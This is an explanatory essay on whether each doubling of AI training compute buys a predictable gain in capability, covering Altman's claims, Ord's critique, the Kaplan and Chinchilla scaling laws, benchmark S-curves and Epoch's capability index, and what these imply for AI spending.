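# Does each doubling of compute buy a predictable gain in AI capability, and what does that mean for spending on AI?

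## What does it mean to say that each doubling of compute buys a fixed gain?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Since about 2019, developers have improved them largely by making them bigger and training them on more text with much more calculation, or "compute". Many people who build these systems or forecast what they will do believe that each doubling of compute raises ability by about the same amount. Compute costs money, so whether they are right affects how much companies should spend.

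### Compute, training and inference

The industry calls this calculation compute and measures it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers use training compute once, to make a model, and inference compute every time someone asks the finished model for something.

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives rough figures for the compute used to train three successive OpenAI models: 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 (2019), 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 (2020) and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023). GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before, which is a little over six doublings, since six doublings multiply a number by 64. A single chip sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 600 years to complete GPT-4's training, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel.

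Producing a single answer takes very little compute compared with training the model. By a common rule of thumb, a model does about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside it) for each token, or fragment of a word, that it produces. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so one token takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. By this estimate, GPT-3 would have to write close to 900 billion tokens to use as much compute as its training did. A service with a billion users would reach that total at 900 tokens per user.

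Nobody outside OpenAI knows the GPT-4 figure exactly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated it from the hardware and the length of the training run, and labels the estimate low-precision. Epoch's larger table of models puts GPT-2 at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, half of Ord's number, which makes the step to GPT-3 about 160-fold, or 7.3 doublings. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch sometimes infers a model's compute from its test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size, about one doubling, matters little across the roughly twelve doublings between GPT-2 and GPT-4 but a good deal between two neighbouring models. Estimates inferred from test scores also can't serve as evidence that scores follow compute, because Epoch had to assume that relation to make them.

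### The formula

Written out, the rule is:

*capability = a + b × log₂(compute)*

Here log₂(compute) is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 unit of compute to the amount used. The constant *a* sets the starting level, and *b* is the gain per doubling. Doubling the compute adds 1 to the logarithm, so it adds *b* to capability, whether the starting model is small or huge. People call this logarithmic returns.

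Suppose a model scores 100 on some test and *b*, the gain per doubling, is 5 points. A score of 105 then takes twice the compute, 110 takes four times as much, and 150 takes 1,024 times as much. Each doubling adds as much compute as the previous model used, so going from 8 units to 16 takes 8 more.

If compute doubles every six months, the model gains two doublings a year. At yearly intervals, its compute is 1, 4, 16 and 64, and its score is 100, 110, 120 and 130. Capability rises in a straight line over time because compute rises exponentially. This is close to the real pace. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.4 a year since 2010, which works out to a doubling in a little under six months.

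Capability rises in a straight line over time only while compute grows exponentially. If a developer instead added the same amount of compute each year, going from 1 unit to 2, 3 and then 4, the yearly gains in the example would shrink from 5 points to 2.9 and then 2.1. Developers have to pay for much of the exponential growth. When Epoch AI split the growth in training compute into its parts, faster chips accounted for a factor of about 1.4 a year, more chips for 1.7 and longer training runs for 1.5. Faster chips come from general progress in hardware, but using more chips and running them for longer means paying for more chip-hours. This is why Ord remarks that AI progress is impressive as a function of time even if it is unimpressive as a function of resources.

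Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Ord, relying on Epoch's estimates, says it cuts the compute required to about a third each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute itself, this makes "effective compute" grow about twelvefold a year. In the formula, a threefold gain in efficiency works like three times the compute, so it adds *b* × log₂(3), or about 8 points in the example, at every level of compute. It therefore raises *a* but leaves *b* unchanged, and the next 5 points still require a doubling of compute. Ord compares this to reducing the constant factor in an exponential-time algorithm, which computer scientists do not regard as great progress.

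An estimate of *b*, the gain per doubling, will also be too high if it credits the gains from better algorithms to raw compute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024) that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 included one to two orders of magnitude of algorithmic gains, besides the extra compute. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings. If the two models are 60 points apart on some scale, dividing by the roughly twelve doublings of raw compute gives about 4.9 points per doubling. Counting the better algorithms too, there were between 15.6 and 18.9 doublings of effective compute, and the gain per doubling drops to between 3.2 and 3.8 points.

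### Altman's three observations

The best-known statement of the rule is in *Three Observations*, a short essay from February 2025 by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. He adds that one can apparently "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". His version combines three inputs into the single input of the formula above, though the three need not have the same slope.

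Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that people use much more of it as it gets cheaper. For example, he says the price per token fell by a factor of about 150 between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He compares this with Moore's law, which he puts at a factor of two every eighteen months.

Third, he says that the social and economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" is "super-exponential". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

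The first observation is not enough on its own to support that conclusion. A buyer who accepts it knows how many points of capability each extra dollar will bring, but not what a point is worth. The table below uses invented figures to show how much the conclusion depends on that value. Spending on compute doubles from each row to the next, and capability rises by 5 points. The last three columns use different rules for converting capability into value. All sums are in billions of dollars.

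| Compute bill | Capability | Value if each step adds 4 | Value if it doubles every 10 points | Value if it grows faster than exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 105 | 8 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 4 | 110 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | 115 | 16 | 11.3 | 30 |
| 16 | 120 | 20 | 16 | 90 |
| 32 | 125 | 24 | 22.6 | 315 |

If each doubling of compute adds a fixed 4 billion in value, the last doubling that pays for itself takes the bill from 4 billion to 8 billion, and it only breaks even. Under the middle rule, value grows exponentially with capability, but the best place to stop is a bill of 4 billion, earlier than most people would guess from the word "exponential". Value doubles with every 10 points of capability, but gaining 10 points takes two doublings of compute, so value grows only as the square root of the bill.

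In general, if value doubles every *d* points, the two rules combine to make value proportional to compute raised to the power *b/d*. Spending more keeps paying when *d* is smaller than *b*, that is, when value more than doubles with each doubling of compute. Exponential growth in value is therefore sufficient only if it is fast enough. Value that grows faster than any exponential will eventually outgrow the cost for any positive *b*, so Altman's third observation needs to be as strong as he makes it. The point where value overtakes cost may be a long way off, though, and a developer could run out of money or chips before reaching it.

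Altman's essay offers no evidence for its third observation, and whether useful work grows that way with compute is an empirical question. He is also describing the social and economic value that society gains, while an investor recovers only the part that customers pay for. Altman himself suggests that AI may resemble the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that few people now think about transistor companies. His second observation makes it harder still for investors to recover their money, since a company that has bought a given level of capability can expect the price of that level to be a tenth as high a year later.

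### Predictable, large, worth the money

Arguments about scaling often go wrong because one side defends the regularity of the gains while the other attacks their size or price. The two sides largely agree that the gains are regular. Aschenbrenner claims that models get better predictably and reliably with each order of magnitude of effective compute. Ord, a critic, calls the scaling laws (the fitted formulas that relate performance to compute, data and size) impressively smooth and long-lasting. The evidence for these laws comes mostly from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, which is quite different from what a customer would call intelligence.

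Ord calls the record "poor but predictable scaling" because he thinks the gains were small for the compute used. He grants that the leaps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were very perceptible, but says anyone who put 70 times the resources into something would hope for a perceptible improvement. In computer science, a method that needs exponentially more resources for each equal step usually looks like brute force. Aschenbrenner looks at the same three models and sees progress from preschooler to elementary schooler to smart high-schooler in four years. The two barely disagree about what the models could do, but Ord compares the gain with the compute used, while Aschenbrenner compares it with the time taken.

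A gain can be small for its cost and still be worth buying. Ord attributes the early enthusiasm of Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, then researchers at OpenAI, to how much room they saw for scaling. They saw that a large company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and that the result might be systems able to replace more than half of human labour. Ord adds the condition that each generation of models has to earn enough to pay for training the next, at least until something other than money, such as electricity or chip production, becomes the limit.

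Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, has given figures that show how easily that condition can fail. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that he is convinced AI at the level of Nobel laureates could exist within a few years, but unsure how fast it would bring in revenue. A cure invented by AI, for example, would still have to go through drug manufacturing and regulatory approval. Anthropic could therefore go bankrupt even if he is right about the capability. If he bought a trillion dollars of compute for the end of 2027 and revenue came to 800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy, and growth of five times a year instead of ten would be enough to cause it.

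OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gives a different reason to spend. He argued in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* (2026) that if the leading laboratories keep improving quickly and at roughly the same pace, the one with the most compute will win. This could hold even if *b* were small, because it depends on having more compute than rivals. It gives a company a reason to keep doubling its compute, but it doesn't show that the doublings are worth their cost to everyone as a whole.

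### What counts as an equal step

The formula assumes that 5 points near the bottom of the scale are the same amount as 5 points near the top. Brock (2026) disputes this in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. He argues that Altman's phrase "linearly increasing intelligence" has meaning only if equal steps on an intelligence scale are equal amounts of intelligence, and that no one has established that they are. IQ scores locate a person relative to a reference group, so it makes no sense to call 140 twice 70. Brock compares this to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which ranks minerals by which ones scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum but about four times as hard as corundum.

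Altman said at Stanford that language models already surpass people in some areas but "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that call for judgment, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* (2026). This makes a single measure of capability even harder to defend, because any one score depends on how much weight its designer gives to each kind of task.

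The choice of measure can change the shape of the curve as well as its height. *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, posted on the online forum LessWrong by shash42 in April 2025, made this point by assuming that a long task consists of many steps, that each step succeeds independently with the same probability *x*, and that the task fails if any step fails. A task of *k* steps then succeeds with probability *xᵏ*. A commenter, nostalgebraist, corrected the post's mathematics and asked how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to a fixed level. If that level is 50%, the formula gives task lengths of about 7, 10, 17 and 69 steps for accuracy per step of 90%, 93%, 96% and 99%. Equal gains in accuracy per step therefore produce accelerating gains in task length. The assumptions are crude, since an agent can sometimes notice and repair a mistake,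 and accuracy cannot keep rising by equal amounts once it nears 100%.

Dividing any capability score that obeys the formula by *b*, then raising 2 to that power, gives a new score that doubles whenever compute doubles. The new score ranks every model in the same order as the old one, but returns to compute are now proportional instead of diminishing. Altman's third observation changes along with the first, because value that was super-exponential in the old score rises less steeply in the new one. The relation between compute and value is the same under either score, so an investor can ask whether the next doubling will pay off without first deciding how much intelligence it adds, which depends on the scale.

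## How closely does prediction error follow training compute?

Loss is the measure with the most regular relation to compute, and researchers can calculate it without defining intelligence. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these values over a large body of text, measured in nats. If the model gave the correct token a 50% chance, the loss on that token is 0.69, and if it gave a 5% chance, the loss is 3.0. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

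The loss can't reach zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If four words are equally likely to come next, even an ideal predictor has a loss of 1.39 at that point.

### The 2020 power law

The best-known early measurements come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current chatbots, on about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. They also varied the amount of text, from 22 million tokens up to the full set, and measured the loss on text they had kept out of training. With the best model size for each budget, the results fit a simple formula:

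*loss = (K / compute)^0.05*

The constant K is about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and its value depends on how the text is split into tokens. The fit held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

Doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 3.4%, because 2^−0.05 is about 0.966. Ten times the compute cuts it by 11%. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. The exponents for model size and amount of text were a little larger. When only the model's size limited performance, the exponent was 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. When only the amount of text did, it was 0.095, and doubling the text cut the loss by 6%.

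Each doubling of compute reduces the loss by the same percentage, so a doubling that starts from a loss of 6 nats removes 0.20 nats, and one that starts from 3 removes 0.10. This differs from the rule of logarithmic returns, in which each doubling adds the same amount of capability. The two rules agree only if capability is measured by the logarithm of the loss, and the only particular reason to measure it that way is that it makes the trend a straight line.

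In his Forethought essay, Ord uses these numbers to argue that the returns are poor. The loss appears to fall steadily in the 2020 paper's graphs, but both axes are logarithmic, and the vertical one covers only about half an order of magnitude. On the compute graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. He says this is better than exponential growth, and computer scientists usually consider a problem tractable if the computation it needs grows as a power of what they want from it, though that power is rarely above 3.

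Ord's arithmetic is right, but the size of the gain depends on how he defines accuracy. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.25% on the right token, and a loss of 3 corresponds to 5%, so by that measure the millionfold increase in compute made the model about 20 times better. The next millionfold increase would take the loss from 3 to 1.5, which raises the typical probability only 4.5 times. Returns diminish on either measure, but they look much less hopeless when measured by probability.

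### How to divide the compute

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can therefore train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using extra compute mostly to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model about five times larger and trained it on about twice as much text.

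*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict their own exponents, since the loss fell faster with data than with model size. A separate fit for training length explains the advice. In that fit, the penalty for stopping early shrank so quickly, with an exponent of 0.76, that a short run of a very large model looked like the best use of compute.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and tried many model sizes at each. At each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size and higher for smaller or larger models. The best size grew with the budget, and the results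 implied that parameters and training tokens should increase in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the compute.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traced part of its disagreement with Kaplan's 2020 results to the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step and which developers normally lower towards the end of training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run. A model stopped partway through a long schedule has not yet trained at the low rate, so its loss is higher than if the schedule had been set for a short run. Many of the 2020 models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

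The new rule comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. To test the rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla on about the same compute as the earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test they tried.

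They also fitted a formula for the loss in terms of parameters (*N*) and tokens (*D*):

*loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28*

The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. The first term, 1.69, is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is and however much text it is trained on. The paper interprets it as the unpredictability of the text itself.

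The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Even this small gap of 0.05 or 0.06 nats corresponds to a large difference in compute. With the best division of compute, the formula reaches Gopher's loss using about a quarter of the compute Gopher used. A better division of the budget was therefore worth about two doublings of compute, and the only added expense was the experiments needed to find it.

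### Does the curve bend?

Ord adds that the Chinchilla results imply even worse returns to compute. A power law is a straight line on a chart of loss against compute with both axes logarithmic. The best results from Hoffmann's team form a line that flattens slightly, so each further improvement needs more compute than a power law implies.

The formula shows where this bend comes from. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, sets out the derivation. If a developer always divides compute in the best way, the size and training penalties shrink together, and the formula becomes

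*loss = 1.69 + M / compute^κ*

where M is a constant and κ is the product of the two exponents divided by their sum. With 0.34 and 0.28, κ is about 0.154 and M about 1,071. The table applies this to five amounts of compute. The last two rows lie beyond any model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Part above 1.69 | Cut in loss from the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
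| 10¹⁹ | 2.99 | 1.30 | 4.4% |
| 10²¹ | 2.33 | 0.64 | 2.8% |
| 10²³ | 2.01 | 0.32 | 1.6% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.85 | 0.16 | 0.8% |
| 10²⁷ | 1.77 | 0.08 | 0.4% |

Ord is right that the total loss does not follow a power law. The gain per doubling shrinks from row to row instead of staying at 3.4%. The bend would appear with any training method, though, because a loss that can't go below 1.69 has to flatten as it gets close. The part above 1.69 still follows an exact power law, and each doubling of compute removes about 10% of it. Halving that part takes about 6.5 doublings, or 90 times the compute, which is far less than a million times. But compute still has to grow as the 6.5th power of the reduction, twice the power Ord calls usual in computer science.

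Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends must eventually level off, and guessed that this would happen at a loss of about 1.7 and around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), give or take an order of magnitude. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 20 times that amount. Extending their formula to GPT-4's compute gives a loss of 1.43, lower than they thought any model could reach on their text. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, an online post that rewrites the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute, makes the same comparison and therefore finds the flattening unsurprising.

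They also argued for judging models by their distance from the floor. If someone adds a string of random tokens to every passage in the test, the loss rises by a fixed amount that no model can remove. Every percentage improvement then looks smaller, although the models are as good as before. Real text already contains some unpredictability of this kind. They suggested that a small decrease in loss near the floor could represent a large gain in quality. If so, the last column of the table understates the gains from the later doublings, but nobody can tell by how much from the loss alone.

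*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies report an exponent of about 0.05 when they fit a power law without an irreducible term. The curve also explains this result, because a power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and a straight line fits a short stretch of a gentle curve quite well. Over the first two rows of the table, the cut per doubling falls from 4.4% to 2.8%, and Kaplan's 3.4% lies between them.

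The estimated floor of 1.69 is much less certain than its two decimals suggest. It comes from fitting five constants at once and extrapolating well below the losses of most models in the fit. The same fit gives an exponent of 0.46 for how model size should grow with compute, with a reported range of 0.454 to 0.455. That range doesn't overlap with the 0.488 to 0.502 found by reading the best model directly off the training curves. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partially reconstructed the data, disputes these confidence intervals. Lu's own illustration uses κ = 0.063 instead of the 0.154 that follows from the published constants. With κ = 0.063, halving the part of the loss above the floor would take 16 doublings of compute. The loss that a given budget will reach is therefore easier to estimate than the lowest loss possible.

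### Forecasting a large run from small ones

Developers use these scaling laws mostly to plan. A company can afford to train its largest model only once, so it first trains a series of much smaller models with the same method, fits a curve to their losses, and extends the curve to predict the largest model's loss.

The choice of curve matters a lot when forecasting far beyond the small runs. Suppose those runs lie exactly on the formula above, at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, with losses of 2.99, 2.60 and 2.33. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 70% as much as the previous one did. Continuing this pattern for four more tenfold increases gives a forecast of 1.85 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A plain power law through the first and last runs gives 1.42. Both curves fit the small runs tolerably, but the power law's forecast is below the lowest loss the formula allows.

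OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an early public example of forecasting prediction error from compute. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible term to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, more than 13 doublings below it. It used the fit to forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. The forecast, made shortly after the run began and without any partial results, was accurate. OpenAI published the chart but not the constants or the amount of compute, so outsiders can't reproduce the forecast. It is also a single success, reported by the company that made the forecast.

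Such a forecast depends on the small models being of the same kind as the big one. OpenAI says it spent much of the project on infrastructure and optimisation methods that behave predictably at many scales, because no one can tune a run of that size by trial and error. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, says scaling requires a suitable objective, rich enough data, a stable network, a good optimiser and working systems. The writer warns that much of the essay is tacit knowledge. If one of these requirements fails at scale, training stalls or breaks down, and the curve from the small runs no longer predicts the large run's error.

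*Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted law also depends on the range of compute and on which training runs one includes. It cites Hoffmann and colleagues, who got different projections when they fitted straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their best results. The law also lacks an agreed explanation, so developers who rely on it are extrapolating a pattern that has held so far. In 2020, Kaplan's team said that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust their formulas. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why the loss falls as a power law.

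### When text runs short

Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute requires about twice as many tokens of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, they projected about 216 trillion, which is more than 150 times what Chinchilla trained on.

If a developer runs out of new text, the formula puts a higher floor under the loss. With only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the training penalty stays at 0.16 nats, and a larger model can reduce only the size penalty, which starts at 0.08. The loss therefore cannot fall below about 1.85, however much compute the developer uses. The first doubling of compute, used only to enlarge the model, lowers the loss by 0.018 nats, compared with 0.025 for a balanced increase in model size and text, and the gap widens with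 each further doubling.

This calculation assumes that the model trains on each token once, as in nearly all the 2022 runs. Repeating text may help, but the formula doesn't estimate how much, and Hoffmann and colleagues left the question to later work. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, developers now almost always make fewer than four passes, and repeat only selected, high-quality parts of the data.

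Developers also change the content of the training text. According to the same essay, they pay people to write out difficult work and generate artificial examples of rare skills, because the abilities they now want, such as proving new theorems, hardly appear in ordinary web text. This can make a model far more useful for the same compute. But according to the essay, the clear laws hold only for the loss on a fixed kind of text, measured on more of that same text. If a developer changes the mixture between one model and the next, the two models' losses no longer lie on a single curve, and comparing them doesn't show the gain per doubling of compute.

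### Where loss stops being informative

The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with what a user wants. A model can lower its loss by better predicting the gossip, advertising and personal anecdotes common in web text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* points out that difficult mathematics can be easier for a good model to predict than a stranger's blog, because a textbook follows a logical argument while a blogger may mention anyone or anything. At small scales, a model that improves on web text improves on mathematics and code too. The essay argues that this link is likely to weaken as models grow, so that further cuts in the loss will do very little to improve performance on advanced mathematics.

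In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with loss on their web text, which is some evidence that improvements carry over between kinds of text. They left open whether improvements also carry over to tasks. They compared the loss to an economy's total output, because its smooth growth doesn't reveal which technologies are behind it.

Ability can change abruptly even when the loss declines smoothly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that loss predicts performance, but that on some tasks performance starts to improve only after the loss falls below a threshold. Someone who has seen only models whose loss is above the threshold can forecast the next model's loss correctly without knowing that the task is about to become possible. OpenAI ran into a related problem on a test called Hindsight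 Neglect, where its earlier models had done worse as they got bigger but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

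## Does each doubling of training compute add the same amount on tests of ability?

Developers can track a training run by its loss, but customers want to know whether the finished model can answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and usually report the percentage a model gets right. If returns to compute are logarithmic for ability as well as for text prediction, each doubling of compute should improve benchmark scores by a similar amount.

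### One test at a time

GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Epoch AI ran dozens of models on it and compared their scores with their estimated training compute. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models did little better than guessing, and some did worse because they mishandled the format of the questions. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, or 3.6 points per doubling. On MATH Level 5, which consists of hard math competition problems, the gain was about 17 points per tenfold increase, or 5.1 per doubling, but the scores lay much further from the trend.

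Three models from Meta follow the GPQA trend fairly well. Llama 2-70B scored 25% with 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, Llama 3-70B scored 38% with ten times as much, and Llama 3.1-405B scored 51% with five times as much as that. Other models don't fit nearly as well. DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with about a twentieth of the compute of GPT-4, which scored 33%. Llama 3.1-70B scored 7 points higher than Llama 3-70B, though Epoch lists the same compute for both.

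Such gaps arise because newer models use better data and methods. They are often larger too, so the figure of 3.6 points per doubling probably includes some algorithmic progress. Epoch's trend also omits many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies has good estimates of their compute.

Even the available estimates of training compute are rough. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range of 2.4 doublings. At 3.6 points per doubling, that range corresponds to nearly 9 percentage points on GPQA, about a third of the gap between the scores of the weakest and strongest of the three Llama models.

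### Why any one test gives an S-curve

A score can't keep rising 12 points with every tenfold increase in compute for long, because a model at 51% would pass 100% after a little more than four such increases. On a test with questions of varying difficulty, a weak model fails nearly all of them, and more compute barely changes its score. The score climbs quickly as the model's ability moves through the range of difficulty, then levels off near the top, where only the hardest questions and any with wrong answer keys remain.

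Statisticians describe this pattern with a logistic curve:

*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))*

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the test's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the score changes around that point, and a test whose questions are about equally hard has a steep slope.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same increase takes about 35 points.

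Suppose a doubling of compute adds 2.8 points of capability, close to the central estimate derived below. That would raise an ARC-AGI score of 5% by 3.7 percentage points, a score of 50% by 14.3 and a score of 95% by 2.2. The gain on the test varies more than sixfold even though capability rises by the same amount each time. Returns to compute measured on a single benchmark will therefore seem to accelerate or diminish, depending on how high the models already score.

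Epoch AI also finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and a saturated test can hardly separate a good model from a better one. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a rough calculation of this effect for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A score of 50% places a model to within about 0.75 points on Epoch's capability scale, but a score of 95% places it only to within 4 points. The calculation rests on a much simplified model, so only the direction of the change deserves much trust.

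### The argument over sudden abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored at about the level of chance across a wide range of sizes, and larger models suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because the scores of smaller models could not be used to predict them. If such jumps were common, a smooth rule for capability would be of little use for planning larger models, since it would not predict the most important gains.

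Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. An arithmetic answer usually earns credit only if every digit is right. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of five digits right, independently of the others, it gets the full answer right 3% of the time. At 70% per digit the figure is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. The model's accuracy per digit can therefore improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, much of the suddenness disappeared.

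The jump still matters in practice, even if its cause is gradual, because a user who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from four correct digits out of five. The 2024 work on loss thresholds also found tasks on which performance stays flat until the loss falls far enough. The logistic curve is consistent with much of both positions, because on a test with a very steep slope, a small, regular gain in capability produces a large jump in score. But a forecaster who knows only that a model scores 0% can't tell how far the model's capability is below the test's difficulty.

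### Joining many tests into one scale

Examiners compare students who took different exams using item response theory, a statistical method that places test-takers and questions on a single scale. This works when some test-takers take more than one test. Suppose every test has a slope of 0.1 in the logistic formula, and that model A scores 50% on an easy test while model B scores 50% on a hard one. A third model scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one, which puts it 10 points above the difficulty of the easy test and 10 points below that of the hard one. The hard test is therefore 20 points harder. Since a score of 50% means that a model's ability equals the test's difficulty, B is also 20 points more capable than A, even though they never took the same test.

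Epoch AI applies this to language models in the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing values that come close to the known scores. The index draws on 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that mark water's freezing and boiling points in Celsius.

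Under the formula, each additional ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, about 1.23 on ARC-AGI and 1.08 on WeirdML. This partly answers Brock's complaint that nobody has shown that equal steps on an intelligence scale are equal amounts, though Epoch AI chose the sense in which the steps are equal. Epoch says that a gain of 10 points should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. For example, when Epoch introduced the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete.

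Epoch's version of item response theory is coarser than the one examiners use, because it relies on a model's average score on a whole benchmark when results for individual questions are often unavailable. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would therefore double its influence on the index. Epoch also describes each model with one number, though developers focus on different skills. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than its overall capability predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models score lower than predicted and Gemini models score higher.

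On 4 November 2026, Epoch changed how it fits the index. The old method found the single best-fitting set of values and estimated uncertainty by repeating the fit on resampled data. The new Bayesian method estimates a range of plausible values for each model and reports their average with a 90% interval. It also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the change was made to better justify the uncertainty estimates and to allow direct comparisons between models. The yearly trends below come from Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, so they use the old method.

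Neither version of Epoch's index uses data on compute or release dates, so the index doesn't directly build in a steady rise in scores with compute. The benchmarks and the shape of the curve may still contribute to such a result indirectly.

### The gain within a family of models

The most direct measurement of the gain per doubling comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method behind the ECI. The researchers fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then compared the estimated capabilities with training compute.

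They needed to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods, which is hard because both have risen together. Their solution was to look within families of models that a developer had trained with the same data and methods at different sizes. Within a family, they fitted

*capability = a + k × ln(compute)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the formula for logarithmic returns again, with a gain per doubling of *k* × 0.693, and better methods again raise *a*.

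Only three model families, all from Meta, had enough data, with four models in each. The values of *k* were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168. At that average, doubling compute adds about 0.116 units on the paper's scale.

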